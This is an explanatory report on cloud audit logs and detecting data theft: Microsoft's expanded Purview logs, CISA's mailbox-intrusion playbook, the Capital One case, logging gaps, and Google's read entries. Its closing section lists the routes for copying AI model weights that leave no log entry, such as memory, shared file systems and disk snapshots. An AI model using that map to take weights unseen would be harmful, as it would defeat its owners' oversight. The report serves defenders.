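In October 2026, Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* described an Azure storage container that anyone on the internet could open. It belonged to 302.ai, a Hong Kong company's service that gives customers access to many AI models in one place. The container held 17.6 million files (22.72 TB), mostly images, video and audio, but also more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and birth dates. Cybernews' researchers found the container on 2 August, first reported it on 11 August and saw that it was closed on 8 September.

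Cybernews said it had no evidence that malicious actors had accessed or downloaded the data. This offers little reassurance, because outside researchers can see that a container is open but normally can't see who else has read from it. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* asked whether there were signs that anyone else had copied or viewed the files, but said an answer was highly unlikely. Neither outlet says whether 302.ai had logged reads.

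If 302.ai had switched on StorageRead logging, the log should show which files strangers downloaded. If not, Microsoft's egress metric could still show how much anonymous traffic left the account. Copying the whole container would have added about 22.72 TB to that total, which would be easy to notice unless the service normally delivered customers' pictures through open links.

A thief looking for personal information could have copied only the chat logs, which TechRadar puts at around 500 GB, about 2% of the total. A copy that size would stand out much less in Azure's metrics than a copy of everything. The metrics would also include Cybernews' own downloads. Azure normally keeps these metrics for about three months, and nobody has said publicly how long the container was open before August.

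In 2023, the security company Wiz found a comparable exposure at Microsoft, where a link published by the company's AI researchers opened an Azure storage account with 38 TB of private data, including backups of employees' computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft AI Researchers Leak 38TB of Private Data* traces the link to July 2020. Microsoft said the incident had exposed no customer data, which it could establish by checking what the account contained. But Tweakers' *AI-onderzoekers Microsoft gaven per ongeluk toegang tot 38TB aan eigen data* reported that it was not known whether anyone had taken the employees' data.

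## What did Microsoft make free, and what has changed since?

Microsoft gave organisations on its cheaper Microsoft 365 plans access to 30 kinds of log entry, including MailItemsAccessed, that had been reserved for Purview Audit (Premium) customers. It also began keeping their logs for 180 days instead of 90.

These organisations pay nothing extra, but they need a plan that includes Purview Audit (Standard). Some also had to run a command for every mailbox before the new entries appeared. The change applies only to Microsoft 365, not to files in object storage.

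### A promise in July 2023, mail records in 2024

Microsoft announced the change on 19 July 2023, about a week after it disclosed the Storm-0558 intrusion. In Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, said the decision followed more than a year of work with the company. CISA and Microsoft were therefore discussing these logs well before anyone noticed the intrusion, so the intrusion probably affected the timing of the change more than the idea for it.

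The new entries and the longer retention arrived in stages:

| Date | What changed | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The rollout began | The first customers |
| 17 October 2023 | Microsoft began keeping new entries for 180 days | Audit (Standard) customers |
| November 2023 | 11 kinds of entry from Stream and Viva Engage | Audit (Standard) customers |
| February to March 2024 | Mail access and other new entries | Remaining US government customers |
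| May 2024 | 19 kinds of entry from mail, Teams and SharePoint, as a public preview | All Audit (Standard) customers |
| Late June to mid-September 2024 | Planned standard release of those 19 | All Audit (Standard) customers |

Stream is Microsoft's video service, and Viva Engage is its workplace social network. In November 2023, ordinary business customers could therefore see who had viewed a video channel, but they had to wait until the following year to see who had opened an employee's email.

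Federal agencies got the mail records sooner. Microsoft tested the expanded logs with a pilot group of agencies for about six months, and in February 2024 CISA announced that every agency using Purview Audit would receive them, whatever its licence. The remaining customers in Microsoft's government clouds would get them over the next 30 days, according to a post on Microsoft's public sector blog, *CISA, OMB, ONCD and Microsoft collaborate on new logging playbook* (ckahsen, 2024).

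For everyone else, the delivery date depends on whether the preview counts. *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit* (arishojaswi, 2024), a post on Microsoft's security blog, announced the public preview on 20 May, ten months after the original promise. CISA says Microsoft completed the rollout in June 2024. But in a notice to administrators, *MC711333*, Microsoft planned to finish the preview in mid-June and the standard release in mid-September. CISA probably counted the end of the preview as the end of the rollout.

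The notice also says standard users would "begin to generate" events that only Premium users had generated before. This suggests that Microsoft hadn't been creating mail-access entries for customers on cheaper plans, which fits what happened at the Commerce Department. Customers on the standard plan could see mail access from 2024 onwards, but there was probably no older record for Microsoft to release.

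#### What 180 days would have covered

The longer retention applied only to entries logged on or after 17 October 2023. Microsoft still deleted older entries after 90 days, the last of them in mid-January 2024, so customers couldn't look back a full 180 days until mid-April 2024.

The Storm-0558 hack shows how much difference the extra 90 days can make. In September 2023, Microsoft published its account of how the group might have stolen the signing key. Wes Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, said the company was telling customers to check their logs from April 2021 to June 2023. He pointed out that customers with the ordinary E3 licence could no longer see anything from before June 2023, and those with E5 could go back only to September 2022 (Foley, 2023, *Microsoft to broaden access to cloud security logs following China e-mail hack*).

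With 180 days of retention, an E3 customer searching on 11 September 2023 could have gone back to 15 March, two months before the first mail access that Microsoft knows of. If the log had included mail access, the search would have covered the whole known intrusion. Neither 180 days nor the year of retention that E5 customers had would have reached back to 2021.

### Which customers got the logs?

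Microsoft moved some log entries from a more expensive tier of a paid product to a cheaper one that a great many customers already had. People often say that it made its logs free for everyone, but as Foley noted at the time, Microsoft did not make logging free for all business customers.

Microsoft's licensing guidance, as of April 2026, divides the main plans like this:

| Plan | Audit (Standard) | Audit (Premium) |
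|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E5, and A5 and G5 for education and government | Included | Included |
| Microsoft 365 E3, A3 and G3 | Included | With an add-on |
| Microsoft 365 F1 and F3, for frontline staff such as shop workers | Included | With an add-on |
| Microsoft 365 Business Premium | Included | With an add-on |

An unofficial copy of Microsoft's service description also lists Audit (Standard) as part of several cheaper plans, including Office 365 E1 and Microsoft 365 Business Basic. That is weak evidence by itself, but CISA's playbook also says that Business Basic and Business Standard give access to the audit log. Nearly every organisation that gets its email through a Microsoft office subscription probably has Audit (Standard).

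Customers with access to the log may still need to switch it on. In January 2025, CISA warned that auditing was off by default for Business Basic, Business Standard, Business Premium and trial accounts, although this would change. By May 2026, Microsoft's documentation described Audit (Standard) as on by default for all organisations "with the appropriate subscription". That may now include these accounts, but the wording is unclear. Small companies have particular reason to check, because they are less likely than government departments to have somebody who would notice an empty log.

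Purview Audit is a product for organisations, so people with personal email accounts, including those whose accounts Storm-0558 got into, have no more logs to search than they had in 2023.

### What does Premium still buy?

The main benefit of Premium is longer retention. Microsoft still keeps a Premium user's records of mail, documents and sign-ins for a year, or for up to ten years with an add-on. Premium customers can also set different retention periods for different services, activities or users, and can download log entries through Microsoft's API about twice as fast.

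Microsoft gives Premium users slightly more detailed entries too. For MailItemsAccessed, the difference is one field, SensitivityLabel, which holds a tag such as "Confidential" if the organisation labels its mail. The label would save an investigator some work sorting through stolen messages, but a Standard customer can still identify the messages and look them up. In Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, Premium entries include more about the application that requested a message and show whether someone joined a meeting from its waiting room.

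Microsoft's documentation makes the remaining difference between Standard and Premium look larger than it is. The page still describes seeing when someone accessed mail as a Premium benefit, but its table lists only the label on that event as Premium. Foley took the 2023 announcement to mean that searching the log in Microsoft's portal and fetching it through the API would remain Premium features, but Microsoft now lists both under Standard.

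Upgrading after a break-in doesn't extend how long older log entries are kept. Microsoft sets an entry's expiry date when it adds the entry to the log, and a later change of licence affects only new entries. Suppose a company on E3 discovers in July that an intruder read its mail in early February. Some of the entries have only days left. Even if the company buys E5, it has to export them before they expire, which it can do at no extra charge.

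### Getting the entries to appear

ckahsen told government customers in February 2024 that they didn't need to do anything, because Microsoft would switch on nearly all of the new entries by default. Three months later, arishojaswi gave a less convenient set of instructions for the wider release.

Exchange has a setting called AuditEnabled for each mailbox. Administrators had to set it to "true" for every user with a Standard licence, even if it was already "true", or the mailbox wouldn't send the new entries to Purview Audit. Premium users didn't need this step. An administrator who saw that the setting was already "true" could reasonably have concluded that there was nothing to do.

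A second setting affected organisations that had changed their logging in the past. Microsoft adds new events to its default list of mailbox actions to log, but the additions didn't reach any mailbox whose list an administrator had ever customised. The administrator could either restore the default, which erased the customisation, or add MailItemsAccessed by hand and keep watching for future additions. The affected customers were probably among the more careful, since most organisations would never have changed the list.

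The command Microsoft first published for adding the events had a misplaced @ sign. Microsoft corrected the blog post after a reader pointed out the error in a comment, but the archived copy of the notice to administrators still has the faulty command. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Finally Delivers Promised Audit Events to Purview Audit Standard Tenants* (2024) includes a script that checks each mailbox, adds any missing events and switches auditing on. It describes the new events as a step forward but is less positive about what Microsoft left administrators to do.

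Microsoft's current documentation on Audit (Standard) doesn't mention running a command for each user, so the requirement may have ended after the preview. The safest check is to test the log itself. CISA's playbook suggests picking a user and a short period, then searching for "Accessed mailbox items" in the Purview portal. If the user read mail in that period and the search finds nothing after a reasonable delay, something is wrong, even if the settings look correct.

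#### Searches are still unrecorded by default

Of the 30 kinds of log entry, two record the words users type when they search, one in Exchange and the other in SharePoint. An intruder in a mailbox with 50,000 messages will probably search before reading, so these entries can show what the intruder wanted. ckahsen called them "critical log events", but Microsoft left them turned off.

Search logs were still off by default in April 2026, when Microsoft's set-up guide told administrators to enable them with a command for each user. Microsoft (2024) had also reminded administrators that the audit log didn't collect SharePoint searches by default. Microsoft hasn't explained why. Part of the reason may be that search terms can be very private, for example when an employee looks up a medical letter.

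According to CISA, once the search event is added to a mailbox, Microsoft's default list of logged events no longer applies to the owner's activity there. If Microsoft later adds another useful event to that list, it won't be logged automatically for the owner. An organisation that follows the advice to log searches therefore has to keep checking for new events itself.

The Exchange search entry covers searches in Outlook on desktop, web or mobile, and in the Windows 10 mail app. CISA's list doesn't include searches that an intruder's own program sends directly to Microsoft's API, and these presumably leave no such entry. Storm-0558 used both Outlook on the web and the API.

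#### A free log can raise the SIEM bill

ckahsen also warned that the amount of data flowing into a customer's SIEM could grow by up to ten times, and advised customers to plan for the expense. This applies to organisations that already copied their whole Microsoft 365 log into a SIEM.

Suppose an organisation with 10,000 employees had been sending 1 GB a day to a SIEM that charges $4 per gigabyte, the rough price assumed earlier. Its bill for those logs would rise from about $120 a month to as much as $1,200. The increase is up to about 11 cents per employee per month, far below the price of a top licence. But the team that runs the SIEM may have a fixed budget and no say in which licences the organisation buys.

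One administrator commenting on arishojaswi's post asked whether Sentinel, Microsoft's own SIEM, would store each mail-access entry in two tables. There are enough entries that storing them twice would add a significant cost. An organisation can avoid the cost of storing them in Sentinel by leaving them in Purview, but then its SIEM can't alert it to unusual mail access.

### CISA's procedure for finding an intruder in a mailbox

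CISA wrote the *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* with Microsoft and several agencies, including the State and Commerce departments. Federal agencies received a first version in February 2024, and CISA released an improved one to the public on 15 January 2025. The playbook explains what each new log entry contains and how to use it, with sample queries analysts can paste into Microsoft's search tools.

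One procedure is for detecting an intruder who is reading mail under a real user's identity. It has one version for organisations that suspect nothing and another for those that already have a clue.

#### With no clue to start from

The first version resembles the State Department's Big Yellow Taxi. The query works as follows:

1. Take all the MailItemsAccessed entries.
2. Read the AppId field in each one, which identifies the program that opened the mail.
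3. Count the entries for each program on each day.
4. Draw the counts as a chart, with a line for each program.

CISA tells analysts to investigate large spikes and uncommon programs. It also suggests looking for programs that have never opened a mailbox before or that open several people's mailboxes. It doesn't recommend alert thresholds, because normal activity varies too much between organisations.

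Suppose an unfamiliar program makes 40 log entries on a day when a company's mailboxes produce two million, mostly through Outlook. On a chart large enough to fit Outlook's entries, the program's line would look like zero, but it would be at the top of a list of programs that first appeared that week. The list is therefore much more likely to reveal this intruder, even though the chart is easier to show to a manager.

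Those 40 entries could also represent thousands of messages, because Exchange combines messages opened close together. CISA's sample query counts only entries. Each combined entry lists its number of messages in a field called OperationCount, and adding up that field would give an analyst a much better estimate of how much the program had read.

The analyst would next compare the unfamiliar AppId with Microsoft's published list of its own applications, then ask whether the IT department had installed something new. If neither explained it, the analyst could use the entries to see which mailboxes the program opened and consider what their owners had in common, which at the State Department was Blinken's visit to Beijing.

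#### Starting from a suspicious address

The second version starts with a suspicious IP address, perhaps one reported by another victim. CISA uses the session identifier, a code that stays the same until the user signs in again, because searching the mail log for the address alone would miss anything the intruder did after switching networks.

The query first searches the sign-in records for the address and collects its session identifiers. It then finds every mail-access entry with one of those identifiers. If an intruder signed in from a rented server at 09:00 and moved to another at 09:30, the query would find the mail read from both. The mailbox's owner would normally have a different session, so the analyst could also separate the owner's reading from the intruder's.

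CISA's method would probably have worked badly against Storm-0558, the group whose intrusion led to the playbook. The query depends on a sign-in record, which the group's forged tokens presumably didn't create, so the first step would have returned no sessions and the second no mail. An analyst would have had to search the mail-access entries directly for the address. The method should work well against an intruder who signs in with a stolen password, which is much more common.

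### What happened to the wider standard?

For email, Microsoft 365 now comes fairly close to the industry-wide standard that the Cyber Safety Review Board proposed in Recommendation 10. It keeps logs for 180 days, roughly the Board's six-month minimum, and customers with Audit (Standard) don't pay extra for records of mail access.

Microsoft 365 still falls short in some ways. The search entries are off by default, and the Board also wanted customers to see when a provider's own staff opened their data. Microsoft sells a related feature, Customer Lockbox, which makes its engineers ask for the customer's approval before they open the customer's content during support work. This doesn't quite meet the Board's request, which was for a record of access rather than control over it. Customer Lockbox also requires E5 or an add-on, so customers on cheaper plans have less control over what Microsoft's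 staff can see.

The Board wanted a task force to write the standard, but CISA does not seem to have announced one, and no draft appears to be public. The companies may have discussed a standard privately, but customers can't hold a provider to it without seeing it.

The Board stopped work soon afterwards, in January 2025, when the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees. At the time, the Board was reviewing a series of Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. It is unclear whether the department has appointed new members since. An active Board could have kept asking difficult questions about its recommendations, just as it questioned Microsoft when the company was slow to correct its account of the stolen key.

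#### Secure by Design is voluntary

CISA calls for good audit logs without extra charge or configuration as part of Secure by Design, its programme to encourage technology companies to make products safe before they sell them. Anyone with Audit (Standard) now gets Microsoft's mail-access entries at no extra charge, and mostly without extra configuration. The search entries also come at no extra charge, but they need extra configuration.

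In May 2024, CISA introduced a pledge that Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed. Signatories promised to work towards several goals within a year, including measurably improving customers' ability to gather evidence of intrusions. The pledge isn't legally binding, and a company could meet that goal without recording any more file reads, for example by improving its sign-in logs.

The programme's current status is uncertain. CISA's February 2024 announcement of the expanded logs cites the guidance, but CISA has since archived the announcement under a notice that archived pages may not reflect current policy. The notice is general, so it is little evidence that CISA has abandoned the guidance.

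#### Federal agencies need more than 180 days

Memorandum M-21-31 requires federal agencies to keep most kinds of log for 12 months in a form they can search immediately, and for a further 18 months in slower storage. Microsoft and CISA both presented the expanded logs as helping agencies meet the memorandum, and they do help with the kinds of entry an agency collects. But 180 days of retention covers only about half of the first 12 months, so an agency with a G3 licence still has to copy its entries elsewhere before they expire, or pay Microsoft for longer retention.

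The memorandum was in force when Microsoft expanded the logs in early 2024. It is unclear whether the White House has since amended or replaced it.

#### Files in object storage

None of the three big providers seems to have extended free default logging to reads in object storage. Microsoft 365 records a FileAccessed entry when somebody opens a document in SharePoint, and CISA suggests checking these entries alongside an intruder's searches. But if the same document is in an Azure storage container, Azure doesn't log reads of it by default.

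Pricing may explain much of this. Microsoft 365 customers pay per user each month, and a person can open only so many messages and documents in a day, so Microsoft can roughly predict the cost of a user's log entries and include it in the subscription. Object storage customers pay for what they use, and one program can make more reads in an hour than an office makes in a year. A provider that logged all of those reads for free couldn't predict its costs unless it capped the number of free entries.

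## Does a log of every read reveal a theft?

A complete read log contains an entry for every stolen file, but somebody still has to recognise those entries as evidence of a theft. A thief with a working credential sends the same requests as its rightful holder, so the entries look like routine work. Capital One's logs recorded someone copying its credit card applications in March 2019, but the bank learned of it from a stranger in July.

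Logs can be incomplete even when the customer has turned on all logging. Microsoft lost part of some customers' security logs in September 2024. Until August 2025, its AI assistant could sometimes read a file without the audit log recording which one.

### A valid credential makes a theft look routine

A storage service checks that a credential is valid and has permission to open the file, but it can't distinguish the rightful holder from a thief. In the Capital One case, US prosecutors treated the intruder's use of credentials as a form of deceit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), the intruder "implicitly represented" that the copy commands came from users who had permission to send them.

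Detecting a theft therefore means comparing each read with what the same credential normally does. Five kinds of difference are useful, but each also has innocent causes:

| What is unusual | Possible theft | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A command-line tool opens files that only the payroll program normally opens | An engineer is repairing the payroll program |
| Network | The requests come from a privacy service | An employee is travelling |
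| Time | Reads begin at 3 a.m. on a Sunday | Somebody has rescheduled the backup |
| Volume | An account that reads 50 files a day reads 40,000 | The finance team is preparing the annual accounts |
| Set of files | An account that reads only invoices opens every folder in turn | A new search tool is building its index |

A large company probably sees several of these innocent events every week. Two or three unusual features together are much better evidence of theft than one. An engineer repairing the payroll program would probably work from a company address on a weekday and open a handful of files. If an unfamiliar tool copies every payroll file at 3 a.m. from a network the company has never used, few innocent explanations fit.

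These comparisons also need a history of normal activity, which an account created last week doesn't have yet. If a thief was already reading files when the company began measuring what was normal, the baseline includes the thief's reads.

### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose a company's staff and programs make 10 million legitimate reads a day, and a detection rule wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of them. The rule would raise 100 false alarms a day. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 25 hours a day, slightly more than three people can do in eight-hour shifts.

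If a thief reads one file a year and the rule always flags it, the company would get about 36,500 false alarms for each real one. An analyst who has dismissed thousands of alarms in a row will probably not examine the next one closely.

This is the base-rate problem. If thefts are rare enough, nearly all alarms are false, even with a rule that seldom makes mistakes. Making the rule ten times less likely to flag a legitimate read would still leave ten false alarms a day, and a stricter rule usually misses more thefts.

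Many real thefts would be easier to spot than this one, because the thief takes more than one file. Someone who copies 5,000 files might trigger thousands of alarms on a single credential. If the analysts group alarms by credential, the theft goes to the top of the list, but a new backup program also does on its first night.

#### What changes when a bucket has few readers

Suppose the same company keeps its contracts in a separate bucket that only three programs may read, and those programs make 10,000 reads a day between them. The company applies the same rule, with the same error rate:

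| | All files | Contracts bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate reads | 10 million a day | 10,000 a day |
| False alarms | 100 a day | One every 10 days |
| False alarms in a year | 36,500 | About 37 |
| Chance that an alarm is real, with one theft a year | About 1 in 36,500 | About 1 in 38 |

If an alarm comes once every ten days, an analyst has time to investigate it properly. This improvement comes entirely from having fewer legitimate reads to check, since the rule is no more accurate.

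The last row assumes that thieves want the contracts. If they picked files at random, only a thousandth of the thefts would be from the contracts bucket, and an alarm there would be no more likely to be real than one for the company as a whole. But thieves usually look for valuable data, and a company's most valuable files are often not the ones it reads most.

With a short list of readers, the company can also use a simpler rule and raise an alarm whenever anyone else succeeds in reading a contract. The number of false alarms then depends on how often the company changes its programs, perhaps a few times a year, and hardly on how many reads they make. The State Department's Big Yellow Taxi rule was similar, but used a list of applications.

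That rule wouldn't catch a thief who had stolen a credential from one of the three programs. The company could also check where the requests come from. If the programs always run on the same two servers, a read from any other address deserves investigation. This check wouldn't work for a bucket that hundreds of employees open from home.

### Capital One had the entries and needed a tip

The court documents show how quickly Capital One worked with its logs before and after someone told it where to look.

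| Date in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 March | An address belonging to the privacy company IPredator tried to reach the bank's data |
| 22 March | The intruder listed the bank's buckets several times and copied files from some of them |
| 21 April | The intruder listed the buckets again |
| 17 July | A stranger emailed the bank about a file on GitHub |
| 19 July | The bank confirmed the intrusion |

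Capital One had the record of the copying for 117 days before the email arrived. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Paige Thompson*, the company confirmed the intrusion two days later and contacted the FBI.

The GitHub file made the search much easier. According to Martini's complaint, it contained the address of a misconfigured server and three commands, which obtained a credential, listed the buckets and copied their contents. Bank staff ran the commands to check that they worked. They also knew the name of the role to look for and the time of one listing, so they no longer had to find a suspicious entry among all the ordinary ones.

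#### Which logs did the bank have?

Martini refers only to the bank's "logs" and doesn't name a product. But the bank could tell him when the role had opened a particular file, which requires a record of individual reads. CloudTrail data events would provide that record, and S3 server access logs might have too.

The bank also saw connections from Tor to its misconfigured server. It probably found them in a separate log of traffic to that server, since the storage service wouldn't have recorded connections that never reached it.

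The clearest warning may not have required read logging. By default, AWS logs requests to list buckets, which the role never made in its normal work. An alert for any such request from this role would have gone off on the day of the theft and raised almost no false alarms.

That rule is much easier to think of after the theft, because a large bank has thousands of roles and nobody could have known that this one would matter. A general rule that flags any role doing something it has never done before would have covered it, but would also have raised more false alarms.

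#### Did an alert go off?

The public documents don't show whether Capital One's systems raised an alert about the theft. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, found that the bank had failed to set up "effective dispositioning of alerts" when it moved to the cloud. Dispositioning means deciding what to do about each alert and recording the decision.

That finding, in the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), suggests that the bank received alerts and handled some of them badly, but it doesn't link any of them to this theft. The OCC also criticised the bank's controls against data leaving its systems and found that the bank's internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings. In a news release announcing an $80 million penalty, the OCC (2020) gave broader grounds, mainly that the bank had not assessed the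 risks properly before the move to the cloud and had been slow to fix the problems.

The bank might have taken much longer to notice a more careful intruder who kept quiet and put nothing on GitHub. Martini found that a user called "erratic", whom he believed to be the intruder, had posted a list of stolen files in an online chat group in June. Prosecutors later alleged that the same person had copied data from more than 30 organisations, including a state agency, a university and a company that sells protection against data threats.

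### When the log itself has gaps

An investigator who finds no log entry for a file normally concludes that nobody read it. That conclusion is reliable only if the log is complete and accurate. Intruders can mislead an investigator by forging login tokens or tampering with the log, but ordinary software faults also leave gaps that the customer may not know about.

#### Microsoft's lost logs, September 2024

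Late on 2 September 2024, some of the programs that carry log entries to Microsoft's internal logging platform stopped uploading them properly, and some entries were permanently lost. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, a fix that Microsoft was rolling out for its log collection service had triggered a bug in these programs. Microsoft noticed the fault on 5 September but took another two weeks to introduce a workaround, which was to keep restarting the affected programs or servers.

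Accounts differ on when the problem ended. The notice to customers that Business Insider first reported gave the period as 2 to 19 September. Mitiga, a company that investigates cloud break-ins, puts the end at 3 October. The workaround only partly worked, which may explain the difference.

The losses affected sign-in records from Entra ID, alerts in Sentinel, and logs that customers collected through Azure's diagnostic settings. Customers also use those settings to collect records of file reads, but Microsoft's list of affected services doesn't mention storage by name, so it is unclear whether any of those records were lost.

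Missing sign-in records can also hide what an intruder read. CISA's method for tracing the mail an intruder opened, for example, starts from a suspicious IP address in the sign-in log. If the sign-in entry is missing, the search finds none of that mail, even if the log of mail access is complete.

Microsoft said the fault was unrelated to any security compromise. John Sheehan, a corporate vice president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had fixed it by undoing a service change and had "communicated to all impacted customers". Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, said he knew of two customers who had lost data and had not heard from Microsoft. Two cases don't show how common this was, but a customer who didn't get the notice could still assume that nothing happened in those weeks.

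A total loss of logs is easy to notice because entries stop arriving, but a partial loss can look like an ordinary drop in activity. A customer can check for partial loss by having a program read a test file every hour and confirm that each read appears in the log. If 30% of entries were going missing at random, the 24 daily test reads would almost certainly reveal it within a day. If only 1% were missing, the chance of detecting it in a day would be about 21%. Losses may not be random, though. In September 2024, only some of Microsoft's programs malfunctioned, so a customer's test reads might all have passed through one that worked.

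#### Files that Copilot read

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarise an organisation's documents for its employees. When it reads a file, the audit log should name that file. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio was testing a product that used the log when he noticed that, for some requests, the log didn't name the file Copilot had read.

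In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman says the log was "empty" in these cases. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault more narrowly, as an audit event that lacked the file's name. If that is right, an investigator could have seen when an employee used Copilot, but not which document it read. Either way, a search of the log for a particular document would have missed the access.

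Copilot can open only what the signed-in user is allowed to open, so the fault gave nobody access to additional files. The fault mattered for employees misusing their own access and for intruders using a stolen account.

Korman reported the problem on 4 July, and Microsoft scheduled the complete fix for 17 August. But Heise's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had already demonstrated the flaw at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, so the gap seems to have lasted at least a year.

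According to Korman, Microsoft told him it would not assign a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, because it would apply the fix automatically and customers didn't need to do anything. When he objected that this wasn't Microsoft's policy, the company said it had rated the flaw "important", below the "critical" rating at which it issues CVEs for cloud services. Korman accepted that this matched the policy but disagreed with the policy. He says Microsoft also told him it had no plans to inform customers.

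Microsoft's argument makes sense for the repair, but not for the older records. A hospital might have checked its log in June 2025 to see whether an employee had looked at a patient's file, found no entry, and closed the case. The fix didn't correct that log, and the hospital would have no reason to reopen the case unless somebody told it about the gap.

Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot after the fix and found that the log now named the files. This small test supports the claim that Microsoft fixed the reported problem, but it doesn't show that every request leaves a complete entry. The log also lists files that Copilot consulted while preparing its answer, so an investigator may find files listed that the employee never saw.

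The log records Copilot's reads as CopilotInteraction entries, rather than the FileAccessed entries it uses when a person opens a document. Korman thinks this is the right design, but an investigator who searches only for FileAccessed will miss everything read through Copilot. Microsoft now says it logs Copilot activity automatically under Audit (Standard) but charges by usage for logs of other companies' AI applications.

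#### Missing records of configuration changes

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found a related fault in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). The fault affected the logging of changes to settings, which Microsoft says it logs by default for every customer. For *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), Datadog Security Labs made changes that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, waited 24 hours and searched for the entries.

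Four kinds of change left no entry in the log, including changes to who could use an agent and to the agent's own logging. Datadog reported this on 2 September 2025, and Microsoft had fixed all four by early October. In November, Datadog found that two of them were again missing from the log. Microsoft at first said another fix was on its way, then said in March 2026 that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog was still seeing it that month.

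Nobody outside Microsoft can easily tell who is right. The fault may occur only in some customers' accounts. Even if an entry appears in a customer's test, it may not appear after the next software update.

### Google's single entry for several kinds of read

In 2023, Mitiga criticised the read log in Google Cloud Storage, which it had tested with logging switched on. Google recorded four activities as the same event, "Object Get":

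- reading a file
- downloading it
- copying it to an outside server
- looking up its metadata, such as when somebody created it

An investigator who found thousands of these entries couldn't tell whether a thief had taken thousands of files or only looked up their details. Veronica Marinov, who wrote the advisory, told Dark Reading's *What Happened in That Cyberattack?* that Google's log lacked "granular" events. Mitiga concluded that the log was almost useless for investigating a theft and cited AWS as a provider that did better.

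This criticism is stronger for metadata lookups and copying than for downloading. Google could log whether its servers sent a file's contents or only its metadata, and whether they copied the file to another bucket. But it can't distinguish reading from downloading, because in both cases its servers send the contents to a program and Google can't see what the program does next. AWS has separate names for looking up metadata (HeadObject) and copying (CopyObject), but it too records GetObject whether a program displays the file or saves it.

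Google replied that Mitiga had shown how Google's logging "can be improved upon for forensics analysis", but that it didn't consider this a vulnerability. After working with Google on the problem, Mitiga published a list of measures, several of which aim to prevent the copying, for example by setting a perimeter that data can't cross or removing unneeded permissions. For customers without such barriers, Mitiga suggested looking for reads at unusual times, from unusual identities or addresses, or in unusual numbers. Those checks are sensible, but they produce many false alarms on a busy bucket.

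Google has since fixed at least part of the problem. By March 2026, Google Cloud's read entry for a rewrite, which is one way to copy data, included the name of the destination bucket. A security team can therefore search for rewrites to buckets its company doesn't own, which is close to what Mitiga wanted. It is unclear when Google added this field, or whether the advisory prompted it.

Google still puts reads of contents and reads of metadata in the same category, DATA_READ. Customers can turn on a "detailed audit logging mode" that adds information about each request and response, which may help distinguish the two kinds of read.

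Google also lets customers attach up to four custom labels to each request, such as the name of a job or the number of a support ticket, and includes them in the log. If every legitimate program labels its reads, a read without a label stands out, whatever its time or volume. The customer has to change all its programs first, and a label is weaker evidence than an identity because whoever sends the request writes the label.

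## What does this imply for model weights kept in cloud storage?

If a developer keeps model weights in a bucket with default logging settings, someone with a stolen credential can download them and the download won't be logged. Turning on read logging for the bucket fixes this, and costs very little for a few large files. But the weights also sit on disks and in the memory of the machines that train and run the model, and the bucket's log doesn't record copies made there.

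Model weights are easier to monitor than most data because few programs need to read them and a thief has to transfer a lot of data to steal them. But the owner can't cancel a stolen model the way it can cancel a password, so read logging is most useful if it triggers an alarm before the download finishes.

### From the training machines to the users

Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion weights and stores each one in two bytes, so a full copy takes up 2 TB. During training, the weights are in the memory of many machines at once. Every so often the training program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights so far, so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. It may write the checkpoint to a shared file system, a set of disks that all the training machines can use like local disks, and then copy it to a bucket.

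When training ends, the company puts the finished weights in a bucket too. The serving machines, which answer users' questions, download the weights from there, keep a copy on their own disks (a local cache) and load it into memory.

A thief could copy the weights at any of these points. On AWS, the chance of leaving a record in CloudTrail differs a lot between them:

| Where the thief copies the weights | What CloudTrail contains |
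|---|---|
| Memory of a training or serving machine | Nothing |
| Shared file system, from a connected machine | Nothing |
| Bucket | The download, if the company logs reads for that type of bucket |
| Disk snapshot, read block by block | The block reads, if the company logs that resource type as well |
| Disk snapshot, turned into a new disk | The creation of the disk, by default, but no reads from it |
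| Local cache on a serving machine | Nothing |

A snapshot is a stored copy of a disk, and many companies make them automatically as backups. If a serving machine's disk holds the weights, so does its snapshot. CloudTrail doesn't log GetSnapshotBlock, the request that reads one block of a snapshot, by default because AWS classifies it as a data event. AWS also puts it under a different resource type from objects in buckets, so a company could log every read from its buckets and still have no record of someone reading the same weights from a snapshot.

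A thief can also create a new disk from the snapshot, attach it to a machine and copy the files. CloudTrail records creating the disk by default because it is a management event, as is sharing the snapshot with an outside account. But many companies routinely create disks from snapshots, so one more entry may not attract attention.

AWS also lists requests to volumes in FSx, its family of shared file systems, as data events. That presumably covers only API requests. A training machine connected to the file system opens files as it would on its own disk, without sending an API request for CloudTrail to record. The company can turn on auditing in the operating system, and some file systems have their own auditing, but either could produce an enormous log on a busy training cluster.

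Theft from a serving machine's memory is even harder to detect. Anyone with full control of the machine can copy the weights from its memory or local cache, and the bucket's log would record only the machine's usual download of the weights at startup. A crash dump from the machine can also contain weights. Microsoft once believed that its signing key had left a secure network in a crash dump.

A training run can leave dozens of checkpoints, which are easy to overlook, and the last few are probably almost as useful to a thief as the finished model. A company that logs reads only for the bucket with its released models isn't logging reads of most of its saved weights.

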